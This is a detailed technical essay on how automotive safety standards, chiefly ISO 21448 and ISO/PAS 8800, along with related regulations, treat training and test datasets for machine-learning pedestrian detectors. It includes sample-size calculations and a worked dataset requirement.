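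The same ISO subcommittee prepared both documents, so this is good evidence of how its members think. But it concerns ISO/PAS 8800, which appeared almost six years after the SOTIF text of 2019. The variety and speed of AI may have ruled out fixed values, but they did not prevent detailed guidance, since ISO/PAS 8800 has about fifteen pages on data.

Simon Burton led the ISO/PAS 8800 project and convenes the ISO working group on AI safety in road vehicles. In a University of York profile, Burton calls for better ways to specify and evaluate safety criteria for such systems. Earlier, as a safety expert at the supplier Bosch, Burton wrote that "a perfect assurance argument will never be possible during design time" and that manufacturers therefore need to monitor performance in the field. *Safety under uncertainty*, a keynote abstract on Researchr about ISO/PAS 8800, lists what popular machine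 learning metrics contribute to a safety argument as an open research challenge.

These statements suggest why a committee would hesitate to set pass marks for data, although none of them is about the SOTIF annexes. If nobody knows how much safety a given score represents, any threshold is arbitrary.

### Vehicle level, objectives and breadth

Some readers attribute the lack of dataset rules to the level at which the standard is written. Picard and colleagues wrote that the 2019 text stays at system level. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) had made a similar observation about a draft of that text in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They found that the draft dealt with performance limitations in the hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle tests, but had no software development requirements like those in Part 6 of ISO 26262. They counted 83 methods in Part 6, from coding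 guidelines to ways of deriving test cases.

This describes the standard well but only weakly explains why it lacks dataset rules. ISO wrote in 2019 that the activities apply to "the vehicle, system, and component levels", and asked developers to list the performance limitations of every algorithm that matters to SOTIF, such as a pedestrian detector.

Perhaps the committee thought that methods for developing software belonged in ISO 26262. If so, rules for datasets ended up in neither standard. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) had recommended that ISO 26262 require specifications for training sets and measures of their coverage. Years later, a requirements engineer in an interview study complained that ISO 26262 did not cover whether data are representative.

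Another explanation is that the standard is meant to be general. ISO describes the 2022 edition as "a general argument framework", and companies could already choose their own methods under the 2019 text. This explains why no particular method for datasets is mandatory, but not why the guidance is so brief, since an informative annex can be detailed without being mandatory. The 2019 document has about eight pages on false alarms in emergency braking, including formulas, and two on training.

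A general objective for training data would also have fitted the framework. ISO could have asked developers to show that their data represent the conditions in which the function will operate, and let them choose the method. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the 2022 edition sets a comparable objective for the scenarios used in testing.

A third possible reason is the standard's breadth. It covers radars, maps and communication between vehicles as well as learned functions, and many of these need no training data. But the committee still treated driving policy, the rules by which an automated car chooses its actions, at length. Annex D of the 2021 draft has about ten pages on it and about six on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 covers an even wider range of AI uses, including engine controls unrelated to perceiving the road, and it still has a clause on data.

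### Driver assistance first, AI elsewhere

The 2019 text was mainly for driver assistance, where a driver can make up for some of the detector's errors. This may have made criteria for data seem less urgent, but it cannot explain their absence from the 2022 edition, which covers all levels of driving automation. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a summary of a doctoral project from 2026, Rabe finds that ISO 21448 "still lacks explicit support for dataset management". Rabe cites no clause for this and does not discuss ISO/PAS 8800.

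The most convincing explanation for the 2022 edition is that ISO had already given the subject to another group. BSI's *ISO/NP PAS 8800 Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal for a new document, includes data quality and completeness in its scope. The proposed work would also harmonise and extend concepts from the annexes of ISO 21448. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ISO PAS 8800 Road Vehicles* (2021), an entry in an archive of vehicle regulation documents, ISO presented this work to a United Nations working party in September 2021. That was five months after voting on the SOTIF draft closed and nine months before the standard was published. While finishing ISO 21448, the committee's members knew that detailed questions about data were being handled elsewhere.

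The annexes may have left gaps that ISO then set out to fill, so the order of events does not prove that the committee held anything back. BSI says that one purpose of the new document is to extend the annexes. The separate project also does not explain the 2019 text, which came out well before it.

The work is still divided between two documents. In 2023 Simkin described ISO 21448 as a general framework for arguing safety, and ISO/PAS 8800 as covering errors of the trained model as well as of the vehicle. *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, shows that the revision of ISO 21448 began in October 2025 under the working group for functional safety. The group for safety and AI has a new project of its own, a report that DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* dates to June 2026. With two groups at work, the next edition of ISO 21448 may well leave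 dataset rules to ISO/PAS 8800 again.

### Why nobody can check a camera dataset for completeness

An aircraft's navigation database is complete if it contains every runway on an official list. Railway track data can be checked even more strictly. Picard and colleagues note that the railway software standard EN 50128 highly recommends formal proof for the data in the most critical systems. For example, an engineer can prove mathematically that the sections of a track plan connect as they should, because the data have a strict structure.

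Images from a camera have no such structure. A greyscale camera with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce 256 to the power of 1,000,000 different images, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Most of these images would look like noise, and nobody has a rule that picks out the ones that show a street.

Instead, a team can sort its images by conditions such as weather, light, clothing and posture. But ten conditions with five values each give almost 10 million combinations, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

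Completeness then becomes a statistical question. Suppose again that someone pushes a bicycle across the road at dusk once per 100,000 km. A team that records at random has to drive 300,000 km for a 95% chance of meeting at least one such person, and 10 million km to meet 100 on average. A committee that wanted to define "complete" would have to say how rare a condition must be before a dataset may omit it, and how many examples of every other condition the dataset needs. The answer would depend on the detector, because some models learn from fewer examples than others.

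Picard and colleagues describe a further difficulty in setting data requirements for machine learning. For a runway map, engineers know how precise the aircraft's trajectory has to be and which algorithm computes it, so they can work out how precisely the map must locate the runway. In machine learning, the algorithm itself comes from the data. This makes it much harder to work backwards from a permitted miss rate to the images a team needs, and even small biases can have almost unpredictable effects.

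### A specification that nobody can write

To check whether a dataset is missing anything, a reviewer needs something to compare it with, which in conventional engineering would be the specification. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They cite evidence that rules can only partly capture human categories like this one, and that examples have to supply the rest. Salay and colleagues give the partial rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 m) tall. A team can use this rule to reject a box around a lamp post, but not to tell a person from a shop-window dummy.

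Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what the public and the law expect of a car and the technical requirements a team can test. Everyone expects a car to notice people in the road, but nobody has written down most of the details. Before a team can record suitable images, it has to decide how far away the car must detect a person, how much of the person may be hidden, and whether the detector must also recognise someone who is lying down or wearing a carnival costume.

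Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as an adequate substitute for the missing specification. The requirement "detect every person in the car's path" applies to unlimited situations, while a training set contains a limited number and may not represent the rest. Picard and colleagues, by contrast, write that the dataset may be part or all of the specification when developers can describe the desired behaviour only through input-output pairs. But if the dataset is the whole specification, developers have nothing independent to check it against.

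Losing the specification also undermines the established methods. Salay and Czarnecki judged which of the verification and testing methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262 would still work. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four safety integrity levels.

| Situation | Verification methods that still work | Testing methods that still work |
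|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods should remain usable. These percentages rest on the researchers' own judgement of each method, but they show that ISO could not have filled the gap by copying the software rules of ISO 26262.

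The same research group still considered rules for datasets possible. Salay and colleagues argue that a team can completely state a general requirement, such as "identify pedestrians", then write detailed requirements for the data and check the data against them. The team aims for coverage instead of completeness in the data, as programmers do when they design tests for ordinary software. The 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki, published five months before the 2019 SOTIF text, goes further and proposes process requirements for specifying, collecting and verifying datasets.

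Both proposals were meant for ISO 26262, but the detector needs the same data under either standard. Because there is no full specification, ISO has good reason not to define a complete dataset, but it could still ask developers to write down what their own dataset should contain.

### What practitioners report

The interview study *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* provides the most direct evidence of how companies cope. Researchers in Gothenburg interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked for five companies, including a car manufacturer, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications company. The other two were academics who had worked on machine learning in industry.

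Besides the missing criteria for variety and completeness, interviewees described requirements that were too vague to use. One team had agreed to collect data "under varying weather conditions", and its developer asked what that meant. Another interviewee asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A third pointed out that requiring images to contain a road doesn't specify what kind of road.

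Five of the ten said that their companies' safety standards gave no suitable guidance for developing machine learning models. The standard they name in the published quotations is ISO 26262, so the study is only indirect evidence about ISO 21448. One engineer said that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but only process requirements for software. The SOTIF annex does not provide such numbers either.

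Another challenge the researchers list is that a function's operational design domain can depend on the data a team happens to have. A company without recordings from dusk could declare dusk outside the domain, and the missing recordings would no longer count as a gap. This is legitimate only if the function actually switches off at dusk.

Contacts at the companies proposed the interviewees, and the interviews took place before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. More recently, Rabe surveyed published methods for developing machine learning systems and reports, without giving counts, that most of the work concerns training and verifying models, with much less on managing datasets. If the finding is right, a committee would have found little established practice for managing datasets to turn into rules, which supports ISO's remark about a fast-moving field.

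### Fixed rules or objectives

Two hypothetical companies build the same kind of pedestrian detector. Company A has 40,000 labelled pedestrians from all four seasons, including 600 people pushing bicycles at dusk. Company B has 400,000, all recorded on summer days. Both write an argument that they have met the objectives of ISO 21448. An assessor can challenge B's argument or its test results, but the 2019 guidance contains no criterion that B's dataset fails.

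Critics object to this. Rabe argues that without guidance specific to machine learning, developers cannot ensure that their datasets match the conditions a function is meant for. Picard and colleagues want a common standard of general requirements for datasets, ideally written jointly by machine learning researchers and standards bodies.

Defenders of objectives can use the same two companies to show that a minimum dataset size would reward quantity over relevance. If ISO required at least 100,000 labelled pedestrians, B would pass and A would fail, although A's data are far more useful at dusk.

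Fixed rules also become outdated. In 2019, ISO described annotation as typically a manual process. If it had required people to draw every bounding box, that rule would now obstruct teams that use a model to propose the boxes and people to correct them. Changing the rule would take time, since the 2022 edition is more than four years old and its revision is still at an early stage.

A rule about data could also create false confidence. Salay and colleagues think a better training set alone is unlikely to reduce errors enough for the most serious hazards, because the number of possible situations grows too fast. They want standards to also require other protection, such as a second pedestrian detector with a different model and different training data.

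These are good arguments against fixed quantities, but they are much weaker against a rule that every company must write requirements for its dataset and show that the data meet them. Such a rule has no numbers that could go out of date, and aviation already handles navigation data this way. Company B would have to either justify in writing why its detector needs no images from dusk or include dusk in its requirements, which its dataset would then fail to meet.

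ISO could also match the effort required to the risk, as it does in ISO 26262. That standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy at integrity level D, the most demanding, recommends it at level C, and makes no recommendation at levels A and B. A company could still set itself easy data requirements, but an assessor could then compare them with the roads, seasons and hours for which the company plans to sell the function.

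## What do newer standards and regulators ask of driving datasets?

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles generally. A company that claims conformity with it has to write requirements for its datasets and trace them to the safety requirements of the learned function. ISO left this kind of rule out of the SOTIF standard. However, ISO/PAS 8800 sets no minimum amounts of data and no pass marks for datasets. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to test the car and audit its manufacturer rather than set rules for datasets. The European Union has a detailed law on training data, but it applies to cars only indirectly.

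### The data clause of ISO/PAS 8800

In 2019, ISO told developers what they "can" do about training data. In clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, it uses "shall". The requirements appear in a guide for BSI by a safety researcher at the University of York, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. A company must:

- define a lifecycle for its datasets, from gathering the data to maintaining them;
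- set up this lifecycle so that the team can revise the data when safety requirements change or problems emerge in use;
- identify which properties of the data matter for safety;
- analyse the datasets for insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement;
- write dataset requirements that address these insufficiencies and specify countermeasures;
- make the dataset requirements traceable to the safety requirements for the AI.

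Four work products document all this: the lifecycle, the evidence from its phases, the evidence from the safety analyses, and the specification of the dataset requirements. Company B from the previous section, which recorded 400,000 pedestrians on summer days, could no longer present only a large dataset and good test results. An assessor could ask for its specification and the analysis of what happens at dusk. Company B might still write a poor specification, but the assessor could read it and object.

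These duties apply only to companies that claim conformity with ISO/PAS 8800. A manufacturer can still claim conformity with ISO 21448 alone.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Qualcomm, describes the dataset lifecycle that ISO recommends. Like ISO 26262, it uses a V-model, but the one in ISO 26262 had no step for building a dataset. A team first writes the dataset requirements. In the design phase, it decides how much of the data to record on the road, simulate or produce by altering existing images, and which details, such as the weather, to store with each image. It then records and labels the data.

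The next two phases are dataset verification, in which the team checks the data against the written requirements, and dataset validation, in which it checks whether the data suit their intended use. A dataset could contain every required scene and pass verification, yet fail validation because the new car's camera sits half a metre lower than the one that took the pictures. Dataset validation is also different from the two earlier uses of "validation", for choosing between models and for assuring the whole function.

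The last phase, maintenance, continues while customers drive the cars. If electric scooters become common after the data was recorded, for example, the team has to decide whether that data is still sufficient.

### From a safety requirement to a dataset requirement

Developers first analyze the vehicle's hazards under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to produce safety requirements. They allocate some of these to the AI system, which contains the trained model and any processing steps around it. Under clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800, they refine the allocated requirements into AI safety requirements and define the input space, meaning the conditions and types of input that the system must handle. They then derive the dataset requirements from the AI safety requirements and the input space.

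For the pedestrian detector, the vehicle-level requirement might be to brake in time for anyone crossing the road. One AI safety requirement could then limit how often the detector misses people pushing bicycles at dusk. A matching dataset requirement would set the number of such people the test data must contain.

The number depends on how precisely the team has to know the miss rate. Suppose it expects a rate of about 5% and wants to measure it to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual approximation gives

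*n* ≈ 0.05 · 0.95 · (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 460

people, provided that each is an independent example. Halving the permitted uncertainty would quadruple the number. ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe the 2 points or the 95%, but once a company has chosen them, it can no longer pick the size of the test set freely.

In their later paper on hands-free driving, Abbaspour and colleagues stress that the link between the two kinds of requirement has to work in both directions. If the manufacturer decides to sell the function for use at night, the team can follow the link down to the datasets that need new recordings. The team can also follow it up from a dataset, for example to find which safety requirement is no longer supported when a third of the dusk images turn out to be unusable.

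The team may also be unable to fill a gap in the data. According to Hawkins, it must then tell the developers of the surrounding system that the AI meets its requirements in only part of the input space. Those developers could add a radar or restrict the function. The list of known insufficiencies is a work product, so a team that later puts the detector in a cheaper car without the radar has a record of what the radar compensated for.

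### Nine properties of a dataset

The team can use these properties as a checklist to turn a general safety requirement into specific data requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues take nine such properties from ISO/PAS 8800. The table paraphrases how they apply each one and adds an example of a failure in the pedestrian detector's data.

| Property | What it concerns | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
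| Accuracy | Whether the labels are precise enough | Boxes cut off people's legs |
| Completeness | Whether the data cover the input space and include all required details | No images at dusk, although the function works at dusk |
| Correctness | Whether the data match the real phenomenon | Simulated bicycles are sharper than any the camera would show |
| Independence | Whether information leaks between datasets | Neighbouring video frames are in both the training and test data |
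| Integrity | Whether errors have corrupted the data | A script damages the dark images |
| Representativeness | Whether the distribution fits the intended conditions | People with bicycles are far rarer than in traffic |
| Temporality | Whether the data have become outdated | The recordings predate a new type of scooter |
| Traceability | Whether the team can reconstruct the data's origin and use | Nobody knows which camera took an image |
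| Verifiability | Whether someone can check the data objectively | "Varied weather" has no agreed meaning |

The list splits the 2019 phrase "bias or distortion" into problems that a team can check separately. Poor representativeness and completeness are mainly forms of bias, while failures of accuracy, correctness and integrity are distortion. For more on bias, ISO refers readers to a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027.

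Completeness and representativeness can conflict, as the earlier discussion of "good approximations of the real world" showed. Naming them separately at least lets a team require broad coverage in its training data and realistic proportions in the data it uses to estimate risk.

Companies do not all have to use the same nine properties. ISO requires them to identify which properties are relevant, and Hawkins uses only four: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. This flexibility suits a document that covers everything from cameras to engine controls, but it makes two companies' specifications harder to compare.

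Developers who buy or download a dataset still need evidence that it has the nine properties. Abbaspour and colleagues looked for published evidence of these properties in several well-known driving datasets. For KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, they found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. They found only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness, because the publishers did not report, for example, measured label errors or coverage targets. They found no evidence of independence for nuScenes or Waymo.

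They judged the documentation, so the data themselves may be better than this suggests. But at least one of the concerns is real. A study they cite found that in two datasets, including nuScenes, the recording cars had visited the same places for the training and test data. Models that build road maps from sensor data scored much lower when the researchers used separate places for training and testing.

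### Looking for insufficiencies before the test fails

Judging by ISO's table of contents, dataset safety analysis takes up about six of the roughly fifteen pages on data, more than any other activity. The 2019 annex only recommended such an analysis, but ISO now requires one. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it should cover the dataset's requirements, design and implementation.

One of the four methods discussed is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the plan. For "images of people with bicycles at dusk", the team would ask what happens if there are no such images, if there are too few, or if annotators label them wrongly. The method is systematic, but it takes a lot of work and depends on experts to see which deviations matter.

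Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard, such as the car failing to brake, and works back to possible causes. One branch may lead to the detector, then to a lack of similar people in the training data, then to the recording schedule. The method shows clearly how a data problem can harm someone, but it works only for hazards the team has already identified.

Failure mode and effects analysis, the method ISO recommended in 2019, starts from the individual process steps. It finds detailed problems, such as an annotation tool that loses small bounding boxes, but it can miss those that arise only when steps interact.

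System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions. Analysts model the work as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback. In data collection, a manager might send out crews according to which tests the detector failed. If there is no test at dusk, the manager gets no feedback about dusk and never sends a crew then, even though everyone follows the process. STPA is good at exposing such loops, but it requires expertise and can produce more scenarios than a team can follow up.

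Like targeted tests, all four methods depend on what people already know or can imagine, so a team still needs field data.

### Checking the data and the numbers

Once the requirements exist, checking the data can be easy. Abbaspour and colleagues give three example requirements: a test set must contain at least 2,200 frames; the training and validation sets for another task must contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated; and annotated pedestrians must be no more than 70% hidden. They check the second requirement by dividing possible datasets into classes. A dataset with 11,000 annotated images passes, while one with 9,000 fails, as does one with 11,000 images of which only 9,500 are annotated. For the third, they test values just above and below the limit, such as 70.1% and 69.9%.

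A short program can check millions of images against such rules and would catch a pipeline that skips annotations. But Company B's summer recordings could satisfy all three requirements. So could a dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view, because the third rule limits how much of a person may be hidden but doesn't require any partly hidden pedestrians. The paper says reviewers should make sure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but it doesn't show the calculation. The figures are the paper's own illustrations, and ISO does not prescribe them.

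*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates for the AI component, and argues that nobody has done so for level 3 systems.

The earlier calculation allowed the pedestrian detector to fail dangerously in 1% of its encounters with people pushing bicycles at dusk. That limit does not translate directly into a miss rate per image, because a tracker can bridge short gaps in detection but not long ones. The team needs a model of the tracker, the braking and the timing to set the detector's maximum miss rate. ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on metrics and thresholds, but leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards.

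Even requirements written by experts can seem to conflict. In the paper on hands-free driving, Abbaspour and colleagues require a component to recognise whether the car is on a suitable road. It must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times per second. If each score counts as one classification, five per second adds up to 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors, while the second limit allows one. The two limits are compatible if the second counts only lasting errors, but the requirement does not specify this. A test set big enough to check the first limit could therefore be far too small to check the second.

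Abbaspour and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and expect teams to adjust the numbers. A team would estimate the remaining risk from test results and tighten the requirements if that risk exceeded a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. This works only if the tests include enough driving in conditions such as dusk.

ISO/PAS 8800 is firmer about retraining than ISO 21448, which leaves open whether a retrained detector has to start again with zero test kilometres. Abbaspour and colleagues report that the newer document requires a company to approve a modified AI system again before putting it back into operation. A team that retrains its detector with 500 more images of people with bicycles would need a new approval, but would still have to decide how much testing that requires.

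### Which standard covers which part of the car

ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two older standards without replacing them. It adapts ISO 26262 to deal with an AI system's malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to deal with the system's functional insufficiencies. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Swedish research institute RISE, shows most clearly how the work is divided in practice.

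ISO 26262 still covers the whole vehicle function and all its conventional parts, including a conventional program that prepares data for a model, even if that program belongs to the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model. ISO 21448 also applies if the function relies on complex sensors such as cameras, lidar or radar. The pedestrian detector therefore needs all three. ISO 26262 covers a crash of the program that resizes the camera image, ISO 21448 covers the danger that the car fails to detect someone, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers how the team trains and tests the network.

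Skoglund and colleagues analyze a case that needs only two, a learned model that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the model underestimates the charge, the car may overcharge the battery, which in extreme cases overheats uncontrollably. The model doesn't interpret road scenes, so ISO 21448 isn't needed. The quality of the training data still matters, and so does their age, because the data reflect the conditions in which they were collected.

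ISO/PAS 8800 applies only if developers give the AI a safety requirement. A manufacturer could try to avoid this by assigning the whole responsibility to the radar and calling the camera an extra. But Skoglund and colleagues explain that when a simple monitor watches over a complex component, the component keeps part of the responsibility unless the monitor can intervene for every way the component can fail. A radar that loses a person's weak echo beside a parked van does not meet this condition, so the camera detector would keep a safety requirement and its dataset would fall under clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800.

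### Automated driving and data quality in general

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on automated driving systems, adds less than its title suggests. According to Simkin, it aims to give an overview of the steps for developing and validating a vehicle with such a system, and guidance on those steps. ISO calls Annex B, which covers AI, an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The specification can thus help a company that builds a driverless taxi fit its data work into a larger safety process, but ISO/PAS 8800 is the more direct source for an emergency braking system in an ordinary car.

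The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with data quality for analytics and machine learning in every industry. Its parts cover terminology, quality measures, management requirements, a process framework and governance. The measures are the most useful part for a dataset specification because they include properties such as balance, diversity and representativeness, for which the 2019 SOTIF annex gave no measure. A team could use a balance measure, for example, to show how evenly its recordings are spread over the times of day. But the team cannot use the series to determine how much data recorded at dusk an emergency braking system needs, because that depends on the danger on the road.

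### Revisions under way in late 2026

Both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are changing. The second edition of ISO 21448 has been a working draft since July 2026 and will replace the 2022 text, according to ISO's French-language project page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*. The project's scope mentions neither datasets nor machine learning. This is only weak evidence that the new edition will omit them, because the 2022 scope did not mention them either, and that edition still included guidance on machine learning in Annex D.2.

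ISO/PAS 8800 is to become a series of full International Standards. The six-year limit for a PAS gives ISO until December 2030 to make the change. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the series' terms and concepts, first appeared as a proposal on 3 March 2026. Another proposal, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, would have made the second part another PAS, but ISO marked it as abandoned on 16 March. On 7 October, ISO registered both parts as projects for International Standards.

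The new structure could move the rules on data. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain the safety lifecycle and general requirements for any AI technology and any use. Later parts are to refine these for particular methods, such as machine learning. The 2024 document focuses mainly on machine learning and is a single volume. Some of its clause 11, such as the duty to trace requirements, could fit into the general part. Rules about images and annotations would fit better in a part on machine learning, which is not one of the two parts registered in October. If ISO divides the material this way, the general requirements could become a full standard well before the detailed ones on datasets.

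### How far Article 10 of the EU AI Act reaches cars

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most direct legal rules on training data. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers need procedures for collecting and labelling the data, examining them for biases that could affect health and safety, and identifying gaps. They must also take into account where and in what setting people will use the system, so a detector for Finnish winters would need data that reflect those conditions.

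This list resembles clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves much the same things open. For example, it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". Article 10 also does not apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector, because Article 2(2) of the Act exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle type-approval rules from most of its provisions, including Article 10. Under those rules, an authority checks a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it.

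The Act instead amended the two main regulations on vehicle approval, 2018/858 and 2019/2144. When the European Commission adopts certain further rules under them for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10. Manufacturers would have to meet similar requirements only after the Commission had written them into a vehicle rule, and "take into account" leaves it considerable freedom over how much to adopt.

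The wording of the amendments affects whether Article 10 could apply to the emergency brake in the running example. In Regulation 2019/2144, the new duty concerns rules for automated vehicles, while a different article requires emergency braking for pedestrians. In Regulation 2018/858, the duty concerns updates to the general list of technical requirements for vehicles. Such an update could apply Article 10 to an emergency brake, but automated driving seems more likely to come first. The Commission's first detailed rules for fully automated vehicles date from August 2022, before the AI Act existed.

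A manufacturer that has the four work products of clause 11 would be well prepared for a vehicle rule modelled on Article 10. It would still have to check where the rule differs from clause 11, because following an ISO document does not guarantee compliance with a law.

### Rules elsewhere

Many countries, including the members of the EU, use vehicle regulations from a United Nations forum. One of these, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, requires auditors to know both ISO 26262 and the 2019 SOTIF document. An auditor trained in SOTIF may well ask how the manufacturer collected its data, but this requirement does not itself oblige the manufacturer to produce a dataset specification.

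UN Regulation No. 152, on emergency braking in cars, limits the speed at which a car may hit a pedestrian target. As first issued, it applied these limits only when the ambient light was at least 2,000 lux, about as bright as a dull day. In dimmer light, the system must not simply switch itself off, but it does not have to achieve the same results. A detector trained only on daytime images could therefore do well in the test.

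According to GlobalAutoRegs, ISO presented its plans for ISO/PAS 8800 to the UN's working party on automated vehicles in 2021, and the working party noted the link with its own activities and agreed to receive updates. The agreement did not commit the working party to any rule on data.

China has come closer to writing SOTIF into binding rules. Its national version of the SOTIF standard, GB/T 43267, is voluntary, as the letter T indicates. But a 2025 draft of a mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, cites GB/T 43267. A mandatory standard can make parts of a voluntary one binding, depending on how it refers to them. Even then, the effect on datasets could be small if the reference covers only the process for the function, which is where ISO 21448 has its normative objectives. The draft's wording may also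 change before the final version.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the technical details to later rules and does not list properties that training data must have. It concerns vehicles that drive themselves, so an emergency brake that assists a human driver is outside its main purpose.

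In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the road safety agency NHTSA can test them afterwards. In 2020 NHTSA discussed ISO 21448 when it asked for comments on a possible safety framework for automated driving, but its 2024 rule on emergency braking specifies what the car must do on a test track. Federal law requires such standards to use objective terms, and a requirement to avoid a test dummy is easier to write that way than a requirement to use representative data.

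The American tests are harder than the original UN ones in one important respect, because they include pedestrians in darkness. A manufacturer whose data lacked night scenes would have a strong reason to collect some. But none of the test dummies is pushing a bicycle, so a detector could pass every test even if its developers had never recorded anyone like the person in the running example.

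## How can a team derive dataset requirements from a SOTIF analysis?

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires a company to trace its dataset requirements to safety requirements but lets the company set the numbers. A team can calculate the most important number for test data, the minimum number of scenes, from the miss rate it has to demonstrate, but it has to determine the numbers for training data by experiment. Published attempts to derive dataset requirements cover a simulated emergency brake, a stop-sign detector and a camera that reads railway signals, and each required someone to choose at least one threshold by judgement.

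### From the hazard to a permitted miss rate

The hazard in the running example is that the car fails to brake for a person in its path. In the SOTIF analysis, the team then looks for triggering conditions, such as a person pushing a bicycle at dusk.

Picard and colleagues look for such conditions systematically by following the light from its source to the camera sensor and asking what could change the image along the way. On a train, a banked track tilts the signal in the image, and vibration and rain also affect the image. For the pedestrian detector, the path runs from a street lamp to the person's coat, then through the air and the windscreen to the lens. This suggests dark or reflective clothing, fog, a wet windscreen and glare from oncoming headlights. Picard and colleagues also use the experience of train drivers, but warn that a factor people never notice, such as temperature, may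 still affect a learned model.

Next, the team needs a performance requirement. The earlier calculation, which used invented figures, allowed the detector to fail in 1% of its encounters with such people.

A recording cannot show a collision that never happened, so the team also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. In the earlier braking example, the car could tolerate misses for about 0.4 seconds when someone stepped out 20 m ahead. If the camera delivers ten images per second, that allows three missed images in a row. The performance requirement could then read:

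*In at least 99% of encounters with a person pushing a bicycle at dusk, 15 to 60 m ahead, the detector shall miss the person in no more than three successive images.*

This is stricter than necessary for someone who is still 50 m away, but the team can check it on recordings without modelling the brakes. Requirements can also come from cars in use. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends using insufficiencies discovered during operation as one of the inputs, so reports from customers' cars could add a condition that the original analysis missed.

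### How many scenes the test data need

Suppose the detector's true failure rate is exactly at the limit *m*. The test should then have only a 5% chance of passing it. If the team accepts at most *k* failures, it needs the smallest number of scenes *N* for which

Σ C(*N*, *i*) · *m*ⁱ · (1 − *m*)^(*N*−*i*) ≤ 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* scenes out of *N*. With no failures allowed, this reduces to 0.99^*N* ≤ 0.05 for a 1% limit, which gives 299 scenes, almost the same as the 3/*N* rule. The last column of the table shows how often a good detector, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, would pass the test for the 1% limit.

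| Failures accepted | Scenes for a 1% limit | Scenes for a 5% limit | Chance that the good detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 93 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 124 | 97% |

With 299 scenes, the team would reject a detector ten times better than required about a quarter of the time. Accepting one failure and recording 473 scenes seems a reasonable compromise.

A detector can meet the overall limit and still perform badly on one group, so the team also sets a looser limit of 5% for certain groups, such as people in reflective clothing. If the team accepts one failure in each group, each group needs 93 scenes.

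The formula counts encounters, not images. Filming one crossing for five seconds yields 50 images, but they all show the same person in the same coat and the same light. Ten such crossings would give 500 images but only ten independent scenes.

### One requirement in full

The table gives a complete requirement for the test data. The scene counts of 473 and 93 come from the calculation. The 10% tolerance for bounding boxes comes from the SMIRK project described below, and the other numbers are invented.

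| Item | What the test data shall contain |
|---|---|
| Situation | A person pushing a bicycle across the car's path at dusk or dawn |
| Light | The sun between the horizon and 6° below it, with street lamps on in some scenes and off in others |
| Distance | 15 to 60 m from the car |
| Movement | 0.5 to 2 m/s, from both sides of the road |
| Partial view | The bicycle or another object hides between 0 and 50% of the person |
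| Number | At least 473 independent scenes, with clothing, weather and street lighting in the proportions found in street counts |
| Groups | At least 93 independent scenes each for dark clothing, reflective clothing, street lamps off, rain, and people under 1.4 m tall |
| Independence | A different person in every scene, and at most six scenes from the same stretch of road |
| Annotation | A box around the whole visible person, without the bicycle, at most 10% larger in height or width than the smallest such box; a second annotator compares every scene with a lidar recording |
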